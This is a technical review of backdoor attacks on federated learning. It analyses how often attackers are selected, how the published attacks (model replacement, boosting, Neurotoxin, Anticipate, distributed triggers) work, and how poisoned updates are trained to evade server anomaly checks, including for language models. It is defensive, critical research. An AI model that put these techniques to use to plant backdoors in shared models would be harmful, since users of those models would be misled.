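A client can submit a poisoned update only in rounds for which the server selects it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a participant cannot control when it is selected, although their single-shot experiments put the attacker in a fixed round. Many other attack papers also set the attacker's schedule in advance. The probability that a real attacker could keep to such a schedule depends mostly on how many clients there are, how many the server selects per round and how many the attacker controls.

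### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the server picks m of N clients at random in each round, independently of earlier rounds. Each client then takes part in a given round with probability m/N, so it waits N/m rounds on average. With a million clients and 1,000 selected per round, the average wait is 1,000 rounds. A client has a 50% chance of being selected within 693 rounds and a 5% chance of still waiting after about 3,000.

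If the attacker controls K clients, the chance that at least one of them takes part in a given round is

1 − C(N−K, m)/C(N, m) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ᴷ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The approximation works well when K is small compared with N. With 100 devices in the million-client system, the chance is about 9.5% per round, and it reaches 99.3% over 50 rounds. Taking part once is therefore easy, but the chance for any one round that the attacker names in advance is still only 9.5%.

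The table shows how many clients an attacker must control to have a 95% chance of meeting different requirements.

| Requirement | 1,000 of 1,000,000 clients per round | 10 of 100 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| One turn within 1,000 given rounds | 3 | 1 |
| One turn within 50 given rounds | 60 | 1 |
| At least one client in one given round | about 3,000 | 25 |
| At least one client in each of 5 given rounds | about 4,600 | 36 |
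| At least one client in each of 100 given rounds | about 7,500 | 51 |
| At least four clients in one given round | about 7,700 | 60 |

In a system that selects 1,000 of its million clients per round, an attacker who can wait needs only a few devices, but one who must participate in a particular round needs 3,000, or 0.3% of all clients. In a system that selects ten of its 100 clients per round, targeting a particular round takes 25 clients, or a quarter of the total. The larger system looks easier to attack when measured by share of clients because its server selects more of them per round. However, each unscaled update has less influence there, since it makes up a thousandth of a plain average instead of a tenth.

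The formula also assumes that every client is equally likely to be picked. In practice, the server picks only from the phones that are eligible at that moment, which favors a phone that an attacker leaves idle and plugged in all day. If a tenth of the million phones are eligible, that phone's chance per round rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Real systems may also be larger. Sun and colleagues suggest ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round. A single device would then wait 10,000 to 100,000 rounds on average, and its chance of being selected at least once in 10,000 rounds would be between 9.5% and 63%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that common tasks converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds. They also argue that training continues after a model has converged and been deployed, so the attacker can keep waiting as long as the model is in use.

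### Two calculations by Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues use two short calculations to argue that researchers who study attacks assume attackers participate too often. Both calculations are for a simulation in which the server picks ten of 100 clients per round.

In the first, an attack needs at least four malicious clients among the ten selected. They calculate that a 99% chance of this requires 71 compromised clients. That would be right if the server could pick the same client twice in one round, but it samples without replacement, so 69 are enough (69 give a 99.1% chance and 68 give 98.9%). The correction does not affect their argument, which is stronger than they make it, because the 99% applies to a single round. Over 100 rounds, an attacker with 69 clients would have a 60% chance of falling short at least once. An attacker who needs four malicious clients in the same round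 only occasionally needs far fewer compromised clients. With ten, it happens in about 0.8% of rounds, or once in 120.

The second calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues consider an attack that lasts five rounds and put its probability at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, which they call almost impossible. This is the chance that one given client takes part in all of five given rounds. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients has at least one taking part in 67% of rounds, and the chance of this happening in all five rounds is 13.5%. If the attack can use any five consecutive rounds, the attacker completes such a run after 19 rounds on average. The 0.001% figure is right for an attacker with one client in 100, but Chen and colleagues consider anything from one to ten clients in 100 practical.

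### Fixed schedules as a substitute for random selection

Most published attacks rely on repeated participation. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, found only three exceptions among the backdoor attacks it compared. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes two common ways to simulate participation. In a fixed-pool model, a constant share of the clients is malicious. In a fixed-frequency model, one malicious client appears every n rounds. Researchers usually add an attack window, which opens either at the start of training or near convergence.

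Some papers put an attacker in every round of the window. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) tests this "persistent" attacker alongside a "random" one that attacks whenever the server happens to select it. The paper acknowledges that a persistent attacker in a cross-device system must have compromised enough clients for at least one to be selected every round. For a window of 100 rounds, that requires about 7,500 devices in the million-client example and just over half of the clients in the common simulation.

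A fixed frequency is easier to justify. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) argues that if attackers are a small share of the clients and no more than one appears per round, the wait for the next one follows a geometric distribution. A fixed frequency of once every n rounds uses the average of that distribution, which reduces the variance between runs and makes methods easier to compare. It also removes the long gaps between attacks, during which honest training wears the backdoor away. An attacker with a 10% chance of selection per round is selected every ten rounds on average, but has a 12% chance of waiting more than 20.

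Sun and colleagues compared selecting attackers at random with having them participate on a fixed schedule. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. When 3.3% of the population was malicious, they compared random selection with one attacker in every round. When 0.33% was malicious, they compared it with one attacker every ten rounds. The two patterns gave similar results, though the fixed schedule was slightly more effective.

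That result supports using a fixed frequency in place of random selection for this kind of attack. The attackers used model replacement, and when several were selected in the same round they split one scaled update between them, so a second attacker added nothing to the attack. The result does not apply to attacks that need several clients at once. The share of malicious clients mattered more than the schedule, and the attack weakened when that share fell below 1%.

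Random selection also makes results from small numbers of attackers hard to interpret. In the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 8 of about 80,000 users and used model replacement whenever selected reached a mean success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. With 100 users selected per round, in 38% of such runs none of the eight would be selected. Even a perfect backdoor that never faded would average about 36% over the 100 rounds, because the model would be clean until an attacker was first selected. The reported 50% could come from a few lucky runs, or from a selection process that differs from the one described.

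### Early and late in training

The round in which an attacker injects a backdoor affects how long it lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the backdoor "pasta from Astoria is delicious" into their word predictor at different points in training, using one scaled update each time. Backdoors injected in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those injected later tended to last a long time.

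They explain this by the way honest updates cancel each other out, which the replacement formula also relies on. Until the updates start to cancel, their sum is large enough to overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor.

It is unclear how late in training an attacker must inject a backdoor for it to last. The threshold in the text is 1,000 rounds, described as 90% of training time, but the accompanying graph covers 10,000 rounds, of which 1,000 would be 10%. The difference matters for an attacker who gets one turn at a random time, because that turn will probably come late enough if backdoors last when injected in the final 90% of training, but probably not if they last only in the final 10%. The experiment also covers only one sentence in one model, so the threshold could be quite different for other sentences or models.

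Xie and colleagues had another reason to wait: when their attackers poisoned every round from the start, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed low and training had trouble converging. They therefore started their repeated attacks after the model had converged, at round 10 for MNIST, round 20 for Tiny-ImageNet and round 200 for CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 clean rounds before the attack began. Success rates from such experiments apply to attackers who wait for favorable conditions.

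An attacker loses little by holding back in a simulation with 100 clients, where each client gets another turn about ten rounds later. In the million-client system, an attacker with a single phone who held back would wait another 1,000 rounds on average. With three phones, however, the attacker has a 95% chance of a turn in the last 1,000 rounds. Choosing the stage of training is therefore much easier than choosing the round, provided the attacker can recognise the stage. A client that takes part once can test the current model's accuracy, but cannot tell from one copy whether the model is still improving. The attackers in Liu, Hu and Shu's report try to speed up convergence before they inject, which assumes that they also take part in earlier rounds.

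An early attack can still do damage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that people may use a model before it has converged if it is already accurate enough, and a backdoor that lasts only a few rounds would affect them.

### An attack designed for infrequent turns

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) presents Anticipate, an attack for clients that the server selects only occasionally. Anticipate optimises the malicious model for its effect on the global model after several further rounds of honest training, whereas an ordinary backdoor attack optimises it only for the time of submission.

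The attacker cannot see the other clients' data, so it simulates them with its own. It draws random batches from its ordinary examples, treats each batch as an honest client, and averages the resulting updates with its malicious one. It then simulates further rounds without an attacker, k rounds in all, and adjusts the malicious update to reduce

Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ [ℓ(wₜ₊ᵢ; backdoor data) + ℓ(wₜ₊ᵢ; ordinary data)]

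Here wₜ₊ᵢ is the simulated global model i rounds later and ℓ is again the error. The attacker repeats the process with new random batches. The resulting update tends to make changes that honest training is unlikely to undo.

Wen and colleagues tested the method against a server that limits the size of updates. They compared it with the standard attack, scaled to the permitted size, both in consecutive rounds and in rounds drawn at random from the first 500. The table gives the average backdoor success rate from the first malicious update onwards, over five runs.

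| Task | Consecutive, standard | Consecutive, Anticipate | Random, standard | Random, Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 64.7% | 67.3% | 47.4% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 69.7% | 75.1% | 57.1% | 72.3% |
| Reddit word prediction | 12.2% | 29.4% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 31.9% | 42.7% | 37.9% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard attack did much worse when the attacker was selected in random rounds rather than consecutive ones, while Anticipate lost little. The text tasks show no such drop. These comparisons between consecutive and random rounds are only rough, because the paper's text and captions give different numbers of consecutive rounds for the attacker. Comparing the two methods within each selection pattern is more reliable, and Anticipate did better in all eight of those comparisons.

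The paper emphasises that only 100 of the 20,000 contributions to the CIFAR-10 model (0.5%) were malicious. But all 100 came in the first 500 rounds, so the attacker took part in one round out of five during the attack, about as often as two malicious clients among 100 would be selected. The early timing makes the attack's durability more impressive, because 1,500 clean rounds followed. In the run the paper plots, Anticipate still had a success rate of about 60% at the end of training, compared with 20% for the standard attack.

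In the million-client system, an attacker would need about 200 devices to make 100 contributions in 500 rounds. But each contribution would be one of 1,000 updates instead of one of ten, and the limit on update size would stop the attacker from scaling it up to compensate. The attacker would need 20,000 devices to supply the same 2% of updates during the attack. Wen and colleagues chose the number of malicious rounds so that the standard attack would have some success, and they did not test a client selected only once.

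An attack's design can also depend on assumptions about participation. Neurotoxin, a method for making backdoors last, uses the honest update from the previous round to find the parameters that other clients rarely change. A client selected at random will seldom have that update, so when Wen and colleagues compared Neurotoxin with Anticipate, they estimated those parameters from the attacker's own clean data. This version made the standard backdoor last longer but was slow to implant it, and it did worse overall than Anticipate.

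### The distributed attack without its schedule

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) depends on participation more than most attacks do because it divides a trigger among several clients. In the repeated version by Xie and colleagues, all the attackers take part in every round of the attack, and honest clients fill the remaining places. They chose this setup to see differences quickly and to control for the effect of random selection, which is reasonable for comparing two triggers. But it is a very demanding threat model, because if the server picked ten of 100 clients at random, four particular attackers would take part together about once in 18,700 rounds.

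The version with one scaled update per attacker is less demanding because the pieces can arrive in different rounds. Xie and colleagues varied the interval between them. When all the attackers submitted scaled updates in the same round, the combined change was so large that the model failed at its main task. On MNIST and a set of loan records, the attack worked best at a particular interval, and at longer intervals the early pieces lost their effect on the model. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, intervals from one to 50 rounds made little difference.

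Random selection would often produce workable intervals in a simulation with 100 clients, where it takes about 20 rounds on average for all four attackers to be selected. In the million-client system it would take about 2,100 rounds, far longer than the intervals tested.

DBA did worse than an ordinary trigger in Dao and colleagues' re-test under random selection, where the attacker controlled 10% of the clients and had a window of 300 rounds after convergence. On CIFAR-10, DBA's success rate peaked at 46.1%, so its lifespan, the number of rounds above 50%, was zero, compared with 263 for the ordinary trigger. The re-test also contradicted Xie and colleagues' finding that DBA was stronger than an ordinary trigger against two defences, RFA, which replaces the average with a kind of median, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients with similar updates. In the CIFAR-10 re-test, DBA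 reached a success rate of 61.6% against RFA and 22.6% against FoolsGold, while the ordinary trigger reached 81.0% and 86.5%.

Dao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of simultaneous participation. This explains the CIFAR-10 result well, since four or more attackers would be selected together in only 0.8% of rounds. It explains the result on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST less well. With 355 malicious clients out of 3,550 and 30 clients selected per round, four or more attackers would be selected together in about 35% of rounds, yet DBA's success rate was only 0.2%. Something else probably contributed, possibly the position of the trigger pieces. Xie and colleagues had found that DBA can fail when the pieces are too far apart or cover the middle of the image.

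### Ideal and practical settings

Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison with TFLlib, their framework for testing attacks. They simulated 100 clients with ten taking part in each round, used FedAvg without extra defences, and varied the poison ratio, apparently the share of malicious clients, from 1% to 10%. They used two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), two text datasets (IMDB film reviews and AGNews articles) and two tabular datasets (Purchase100 shopping histories and Texas100 hospital discharges). They ran six backdoor attacks on the image data and four on the other data. They averaged the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds, rather than reporting only its final value, and measured how much it fluctuated.

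In the "ideal" setting, several attacks had success rates near the maximum on many of the datasets. The "practical" setting produced much more varied results:

- On Texas100, the edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, remained effective. DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates at every poison ratio.
- On Purchase100, DBA did well at one poison ratio, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement was largely ineffective.
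- On CIFAR-10, IMDB and AGNews, several attacks still had high success rates. The stronger attacks on the two text datasets also did little damage to ordinary accuracy, which makes them more worrying in practice.

Attack success rates fluctuated widely from round to round on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and both tabular datasets, and a higher poison ratio did not always raise them. Reporting only the last round could easily make an unstable attack look reliable.

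Chen and colleagues partly attribute the gap to practical attackers not taking part in every round, but their experiment cannot show this. They define the ideal setting as having IID data (except on FEMNIST, which keeps its division by writer), equally fast devices and reliable connections. They define the practical setting as having non-IID data with α = 0.9, slower devices that train for fewer passes, and uploads that sometimes fail. They say that malicious clients go through the same random selection as honest ones, and they do not limit this to the practical setting. Attackers may therefore have participated equally often in both settings, apart from the failed uploads.

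The poor results for model replacement are also hard to interpret. The attack depends on scaling, which Chen and colleagues exclude from their practical threat model, and they do not report the scaling factors they used. If they ran the attack without scaling, its failure on the tabular data would be the ordinary effect of dilution.

Even in the practical setting, an attacker participates far more often than a phone would. One malicious client among 100 takes part in about 50 of the 500 rounds used for text and records, and in about 200 of the 2,000 rounds used for images.

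## Control of local training and the learning rate

After the server selects a malicious client, the attacker's influence depends on how much of that client it controls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give their attacker four powers, and later papers often adopt the same assumptions. An attacker who runs the official software unmodified has only one of these powers, control of the data.

### The four powers

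**Local data.** The attacker chooses the examples and labels on which the client trains. This is enough for data poisoning.

The attacker sets the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the loss function, and can stop training as soon as the model has learned the backdoor. In the word-prediction attack, the attacker computed the loss only on the last word of the trigger sentence, which it could not have made the official software do by changing the data alone.

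The attacker can alter the trained model before submitting it, mainly by scaling up the update. Some systems save bandwidth by having clients send only a random selection of weights, but the attacker can instead send all of them or leave out only those close to zero.

An attacker who controls local training can change it from round to round, for example by raising the scaling factor until the backdoor works. An attacker who only supplies data can also vary the data over time, but cannot see the model and so cannot adapt the data to it.

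Attackers who control only their data can do more under some threat models than others. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious clients mislabel images or add a small white pattern to them, then train as the protocol requires. They train only the last layer, on top of a fixed network that converts each image into numbers. A trigger such as the white pattern can therefore work only if it already changes the fixed network's output in a way that the last layer can use.

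*ProtegoFed* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning language models on instructions, assumes even less access. Its attacker supplies poisoned question-and-answer pairs, which honest clients unknowingly collect. The attacker doesn't need to control any client, but the threat model must specify how much of the poisoned data the clients collect. *ProtegoFed* assumes that most data are clean overall, although poisoned data may make up most of the data on some clients.

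### Choosing a learning rate

A low learning rate tends to produce a backdoored model that stays close to the global one and keeps most of its ordinary accuracy. Scaling the attacker's update is also less conspicuous when the two models are close, because a factor of 100 then multiplies a smaller distance.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also use a low learning rate to make the backdoor last. They compare the backdoor's fading to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old task as it learns a new one. Penalising changes to important weights, a standard remedy for forgetting, did not help. Lowering the attacker's learning rate did, probably because a smaller change to the model gives honest clients less to correct.

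The table compares their settings with those of EDBA, the attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*.

| Experiment | Honest clients | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 passes at 0.1 | 6 passes, starting at 0.05 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Reddit | 2 passes at 20 | 10 passes, starting at 2 |
| EDBA, four image datasets | 12 passes at 0.01 | 2 passes at 0.05 |
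| EDBA, Yelp reviews | 2 passes at 0.0002 | 2 passes at 0.0005 |
| EDBA, IMDB film reviews | 2 passes at 0.005 | 2 passes at 0.0001 |

The learning rate and the number of passes are informative mainly in combination. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker made three times as many passes as an honest client but divided its learning rate by ten after every two passes. The rates summed over all passes come to 0.111 for the attacker and 0.2 for an honest client. With gradients of equal size and the same number of steps per pass, the attacker could move the model only about half as far. This sum is less informative for Reddit, because the attacker trained on 1,000 sentences and an honest user had 247 posts on average.

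EDBA's image attacker uses five times the learning rate of an honest client but makes a sixth as many passes over its data. The learning rate multiplied by the number of passes is therefore similar, at 0.10 for the attacker and 0.12 for an honest client. EDBA also penalises distance from the global model, which directly limits how far the attacker's model moves. Its backdoor lasted more than 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 after the attackers left, so a durable attack does not require a low learning rate. However, its attackers had taken part for 400 rounds, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a low rate to try to make a single injection last.

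The attacker's learning rate can also be too low. In the single-shot image attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the backdoor weakened after injection and later recovered. They say that a higher rate prevents the initial drop but may produce a conspicuously different model. When they cut the starting rate to 0.0001 to evade detection, the update had a normal size, but the drop and recovery disappeared. They describe this as a drawback, which suggests that the backdoor no longer recovered.

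### The dispute over boosting

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker that wants the model to misclassify one chosen example, such as labeling a particular sandal as a sneaker. The attacker trains on that example with the wrong label and multiplies the resulting update to offset the averaging, which they call boosting. In their main experiment on Fashion-MNIST, ten clients took part in every round and the attacker boosted its update tenfold. After three rounds, the global model gave the chosen example the wrong label with high confidence, and it still became accurate on other images.

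A later version also trains on the client's ordinary data, but boosts only the malicious part of the error. In ordinary gradient descent, this has the same effect as a higher learning rate on the malicious examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the high rate causes catastrophic forgetting, so the attacker must return in every round to maintain the backdoor. They also say the method fails to converge on large networks, and they argue for lowering the rate instead.

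Model replacement boosts the attacker's whole update, including what the attacker learned from ordinary data. Bhagoji and colleagues say this is ineffective before the global model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues agree that replacement works better near convergence, but maintain that it works in any round.

An experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues with 100 clients partly supports the objection about forgetting. The server picked ten clients at random in each round, and the backdoor was missing in some rounds with only honest clients. It was still present at the end of training, so the attacker did not have to take part in every round. Their main experiment cannot show how long a backdoor lasts, because the attacker never left. The two groups also used different models and goals, and changing the label of one image is a much narrower task than making the model misclassify every car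 with a racing stripe.

### What control of training is worth

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared how many clients model replacement and data poisoning each needed to reach a similar average success rate over 100 rounds.

| Task | Full control | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% of clients | 20% of clients |
| Reddit word prediction | 0.01% of clients | 2.5% of clients |

By these figures, control of the client reduces the number of clients an attacker needs by a factor of 20 on images and 250 on text. The text figure is uncertain because the paper's introduction compares 8 malicious clients with 400, a factor of 50, whereas 2.5% of the roughly 80,000 users would be 2,000, which gives the factor of 250. The result for eight clients also depends heavily on when the server first selects one of them, as described in the section on selection.

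The comparison does not isolate the effect of controlling training, because the stronger attackers also scaled their updates by 100. Scaling alone might explain most of the gap, since one scaled update counts for as much as 100 unscaled ones. The stronger attackers also coordinated their updates when the server selected several of them together, while the data poisoners submitted separate models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow the data poisoners to change their learning rate and number of passes, but do not say whether they did so in the experiments. If they did, the comparison provides little evidence about the value of choosing those settings.

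Experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues better separate the effect of controlling local training from that of scaling up the update. They put 1,000 mislabelled copies of the target image into one client's training data, with ten clients taking part in every round. The global model did not learn the wrong label. Scaling up the update from the poisoned data harmed the model's general performance, because it also scaled up everything the client had learned from its ordinary data. The attack succeeded when the client scaled up an update trained only on the malicious goal. In that setting, control of training therefore gave the attacker an ability that scaling alone did not.

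They also tried an attacker that did not scale up its finished update. Instead, it chose a training objective that accounted for the averaging and trained until its update was large enough. This succeeded in only four of ten rounds and took about 2,000 steps each time, roughly four times as long as an honest client. A threat model that forbids scaling but lets the attacker choose its training objective therefore makes large updates harder to produce but does not rule them out.

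Data poisoning alone can also succeed when the attacker participates often. In the random-selection tests by Dao and colleagues, an ordinary trigger worked more than half the time on CIFAR-10 without scaling, although only 10% of clients were malicious. But in EDBA's comparison table, the standard data-poisoning attack BadNets succeeded only 9.43% of the time on an undefended server, apparently with 25% malicious clients, which is about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The baseline can vary as much as the attack, so a claim about the value of controlling training should specify how the data poisoner trained and how often it participated.

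### Training an update to look normal

An attacker that chooses its own training objective can also train against a detector. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their method constrain-and-scale, and its objective has the general form

L = λ · L_task + (1 − λ) · L_anomaly

The first term measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures how unusual the model would look to the server, for instance by its distance from the global model. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The attacker trains on this combined error and then scales the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what the server checks, on the principle that security should not depend on keeping a method secret.

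Bhagoji and colleagues tested the idea against a server that rejects an update if its accuracy is more than ten percentage points below that of the other clients' combined model. Boosting alone failed this check in every round. They then added two terms to the attacker's training loss, one for errors on the client's ordinary data and one for the distance from the other clients' previous average update. With both terms, the attacker passed in 10 of 15 rounds. A version that alternated between the malicious goal and the two stealth terms passed in almost every round.

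To use the distance term, the attacker must control training and also work out the other clients' average update, which it does by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the global model since the previous round. An institution that takes part in every round can do this, but a phone selected once cannot. With 100 clients, the alternating attack also improved less because the attacker had less ordinary data to train on. A threat model that includes these stealth terms should specify how often the attacker takes part and how much data it has.

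### Hiding the backdoor in rarely changed weights

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) uses control of local training to protect a backdoor from honest clients' later updates. Most of the change in a typical round falls on a small share of the weights, and honest clients soon overwrite a backdoor that depends on them. The attacker therefore finds the weights that changed most in the previous round's combined update and trains the backdoor only through the others. Excluding a small share of the weights, such as 1%, is enough, and excluding too many makes the backdoor harder to learn.

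In one Reddit experiment, the standard attack's success rate fell below 50% within 11 rounds, while Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. The advantage was largest where the trigger was common in honest users' text. With a one-word trigger, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 122 rounds, compared with 32 for the standard attack. With 100 clients in each round, one of them malicious during the attack rounds, it lasted 154 rounds instead of 56. The server limited the size of updates in all these experiments, so the attack did not depend on very large updates.

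The attack depended on repeated participation. Zhang and colleagues gave every attacker at least 40 malicious rounds, because the standard attack needed that many to learn every trigger. They assume that the attacker controls less than 1% of devices, but some of their schedules would require more. For example, the one-word attack started in round 1,800 and used 80 malicious updates, and the word-prediction runs lasted at most 2,200 rounds. With 10 of 8,000 devices selected per round, each device would take part 0.5 times on average in the remaining 400 rounds, so the attacker would need about 160 devices, or 2%, to expect 80 turns.

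Randomly selected clients also rarely have the previous round's update. If they instead estimate the rarely changed weights from their own clean data, as Wen and colleagues did, clients with different data may choose different weights. Dao and colleagues found that the durability of Neurotoxin and Chameleon depends on whether attackers share a dataset. They give a similar explanation, that Neurotoxin's clients excluded different weights when their datasets were separate. They also criticise the original Neurotoxin experiments for training and testing the backdoor on the same dataset, which can make an attack look more effective than it would be on new inputs.

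### Recent attacks that claim to need less

EDBA's threat model is less restrictive than the label "black-box" suggests. The attacker has limited computing resources and does not scale its updates, but it controls its clients' training, including the objective. It also optimises the trigger by repeatedly running images through the global model, and revises the trigger as that model changes. The attacker therefore gives up only scaling, which is one use of the third power, and keeps the other three.

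The attacker also participates more often than the description suggests. In one experiment, a single compromised client among 200 takes part every ten rounds. The server selects ten clients per round, so random selection would include that client only once every 20 rounds on average. The attacker would need two compromised clients to average one appearance every ten rounds.

An optimised trigger can fool a model that has not been poisoned. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger, and found a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun. EDBA's trigger is designed to do more than fool the existing model, but its success rate on a clean model would still be the right baseline. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of EDBA's reported success rate depends on corrupting the training.

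*SPA* (2025) instead limits participation to one malicious client in a few rounds, and criticises earlier work for assuming several that attack continuously. This is a real restriction, but the attacker can still manipulate the entire training process on that client. To do so, it would have to break into the client software, as in the earlier work.

*BadFU* (2025) is closer to an attack without control of training. Its attacker adds backdoor examples to the local dataset before training and does not alter the update. The setting is cross-silo, where *BadFU* argues that a malicious institution could plausibly hold most of the examples of one class. The poisoned data would then have more influence than they would on one phone among millions. The attack also uses machine unlearning, the removal of selected training data's influence from a model, so the threat model should list access to that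 process. *BadFU* needs less control of the software than EDBA or *SPA*, but it depends more on the attacker's share of the data and access to unlearning.

### Deadlines, computation and unverified settings

Longer training helps an attacker only if its update arrives in time. Chen and colleagues assume that each round has a fixed length and that the server leaves out clients that train or upload too slowly, so they count extra computation as a separate attacker requirement. Bhagoji and colleagues preferred boosting to their slower method because a server might drop a client that was consistently late. The IBA attack has a similar problem because its clients train a trigger generator until it reaches a preset success rate, however long that takes. Dao and colleagues point out that this could delay the whole round, and that attackers who optimise triggers also have to share them.

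Extra passes may add very little time on fast hardware. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per pass over a client's CIFAR-10 data and 0.1 seconds per pass for word prediction on Reddit data. If the attacker had no more data than an honest client, its six passes on CIFAR-10 would take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.4, and its ten passes on Reddit would take 1 second instead of 0.2. Loading the data took 10 to 15 seconds, so they considered the additional training time negligible. However, they used a server with four graphics cards. An attacker using the same settings on a phone that needs several minutes per pass could easily miss the deadline.

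An attacker who has broken into the client software may be able to copy the model to a faster computer, train it there and return the result through the phone. The deadline would then limit the transfer time more than the computation. A threat model that assumes this should include the second computer and the connection to it. An attacker who only supplies data cannot move the training elsewhere, because the official software does it on the device.

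Honest clients may also train for different numbers of passes. Chen and colleagues simulate systems in which slower devices make fewer passes and clients with less data make more. If the number of passes is inversely proportional to the amount of data, every client takes about the same number of steps, but a client with few examples trains on each one more often. Someone who only supplies data could use this rule to make the software repeat poisoned examples by keeping the dataset small. However, FedAvg would give the client less weight because its dataset is small.

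A server cannot enforce its training settings just by sending them to clients. If the gradient stays constant, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 produce the same update as one step at 0.1. Real gradients change during training, but the server would need the client's data and batch order to repeat the calculation and check the settings. Without another way to verify the training, the server can count on compliance only from clients that run the official software. One such way is software attestation, in which a device proves which program it is running.

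## Changing the label distribution of local data

An attacker can change the mix of labels by adding or removing examples, because the official software trains on whatever local data it is given. Researchers have done this to speed up training before an attack, make a backdoor last longer, give an update more weight, and keep the update from looking unusual.

*Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment* (Liu, Hu and Shu, 2022) presents the most elaborate version. Early in training, honest updates are large enough to overwrite a backdoor quickly, and an attacker with only one injection cannot choose the round in which it happens. To make the early rounds more favorable, the attacker's clients first send helpful updates that speed up convergence, which should make the honest updates smaller. They train these updates on data with the same label distribution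 as the population (all clients' data combined). One client then injects the backdoor with a scaled update.

### Why matching the labels might help

The method relies on a bound on a client's drift. Drift is the distance between the client's locally trained model and the model that the same number of steps on everyone's pooled data would produce. Write p(c) for the share of class c in the population and pₖ(c) for its share on client k. Let g_c be the average gradient over all the population's examples of class c, and gₖ,c the average over the client's own examples of that class. Each local step adds at most

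η ( ‖Σ_c [p(c) − pₖ(c)] g_c‖ + ‖Σ_c pₖ(c) [gₖ,c − g_c]‖ )

to the drift, where η is the learning rate and the double bars stand for length. The left-hand part, the label term, is zero when the client's label distribution equals the population's. The right-hand part, the example term, is small when the client's examples of each class are typical of that class. An attacker can reduce the label term by resampling its data and the example term by collecting more varied examples.

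The bound identifies possible causes of drift, but not how much the drift will fall when the labels match. Liu, Hu and Shu also give a bound with no label term for the averaged global model. One client's surplus of a class makes up for another's shortage, so the selected clients together may already resemble the population. A client with matched labels helps the global model only to the extent that the other selected clients don't balance one another.

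### Estimating the population's labels

The attacker can estimate the label distribution without seeing other clients' labels, using the change in the global model over one round. Training on each class moves the parameters in a different direction. The attacker calculates these directions from its own examples, then looks for the mixture of classes that best reproduces the observed change.

Suppose a model has two weights and two classes. A round of training on class A alone would change the weights by (0.6, −0.2), and a round on class B alone would change them by (−0.4, 0.8). The global model's weights actually changed by (0.2, 0.2). If a share p of the data belongs to class A, the first weight gives 0.6p − 0.4(1 − p) = 0.2, so p = 0.6. The second weight also gives p = 0.6, so the attacker concludes that 60% of the data belongs to class A.

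With ten classes and many thousands of weights, no mixture fits exactly, so the attacker looks for the one with the smallest error. Liu, Hu and Shu use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random label distributions and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. It scores each candidate by simulating a round of training with it. In their experiments, 400 trials took about four seconds on a data-center graphics card.

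The estimate was tested in each of the first 30 rounds. In all four data settings, it was much closer to the true distribution than a typical client's labels were, and it was as accurate early in training as later. The estimates varied from round to round because each one reflects only the ten clients selected that round. Averaging several estimates would reduce the variation, but the attacker would have to observe more rounds.

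The settings listed for this phase make the estimate easier than usual. Honest clients take one step per round on all their data, so the server's average is the same as one step on the selected clients' pooled data, which is what the method assumes. Real clients usually take many steps and drift apart. Liu, Hu and Shu expect this drift to matter little for the two to five local passes common in practice.

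An earlier paper, *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), reads labels from the global model using the weights that feed each output of a classifier. On MNIST, training on a class increased the weights into that class's output by about 3.00 on average, while training on other classes decreased them by about 0.25. If ten clients hold one class each and three of them hold the class in question, the average change is (3 × 3.00 − 7 × 0.25)/10 = 0.725, compared with −0.25 if none do. Liu, Hu and Shu write that this method reveals only which of two classes has more examples, but Wang and colleagues also use it to estimate how many clients hold a class.

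Both methods need only the combined update, so secure aggregation does not stop them. But Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker roughly knows how many clients the server selects, how many labels a typical client holds and how many examples it has of each. Liu, Hu and Shu's method requires the honest clients' learning rate and number of steps, and examples of every class.

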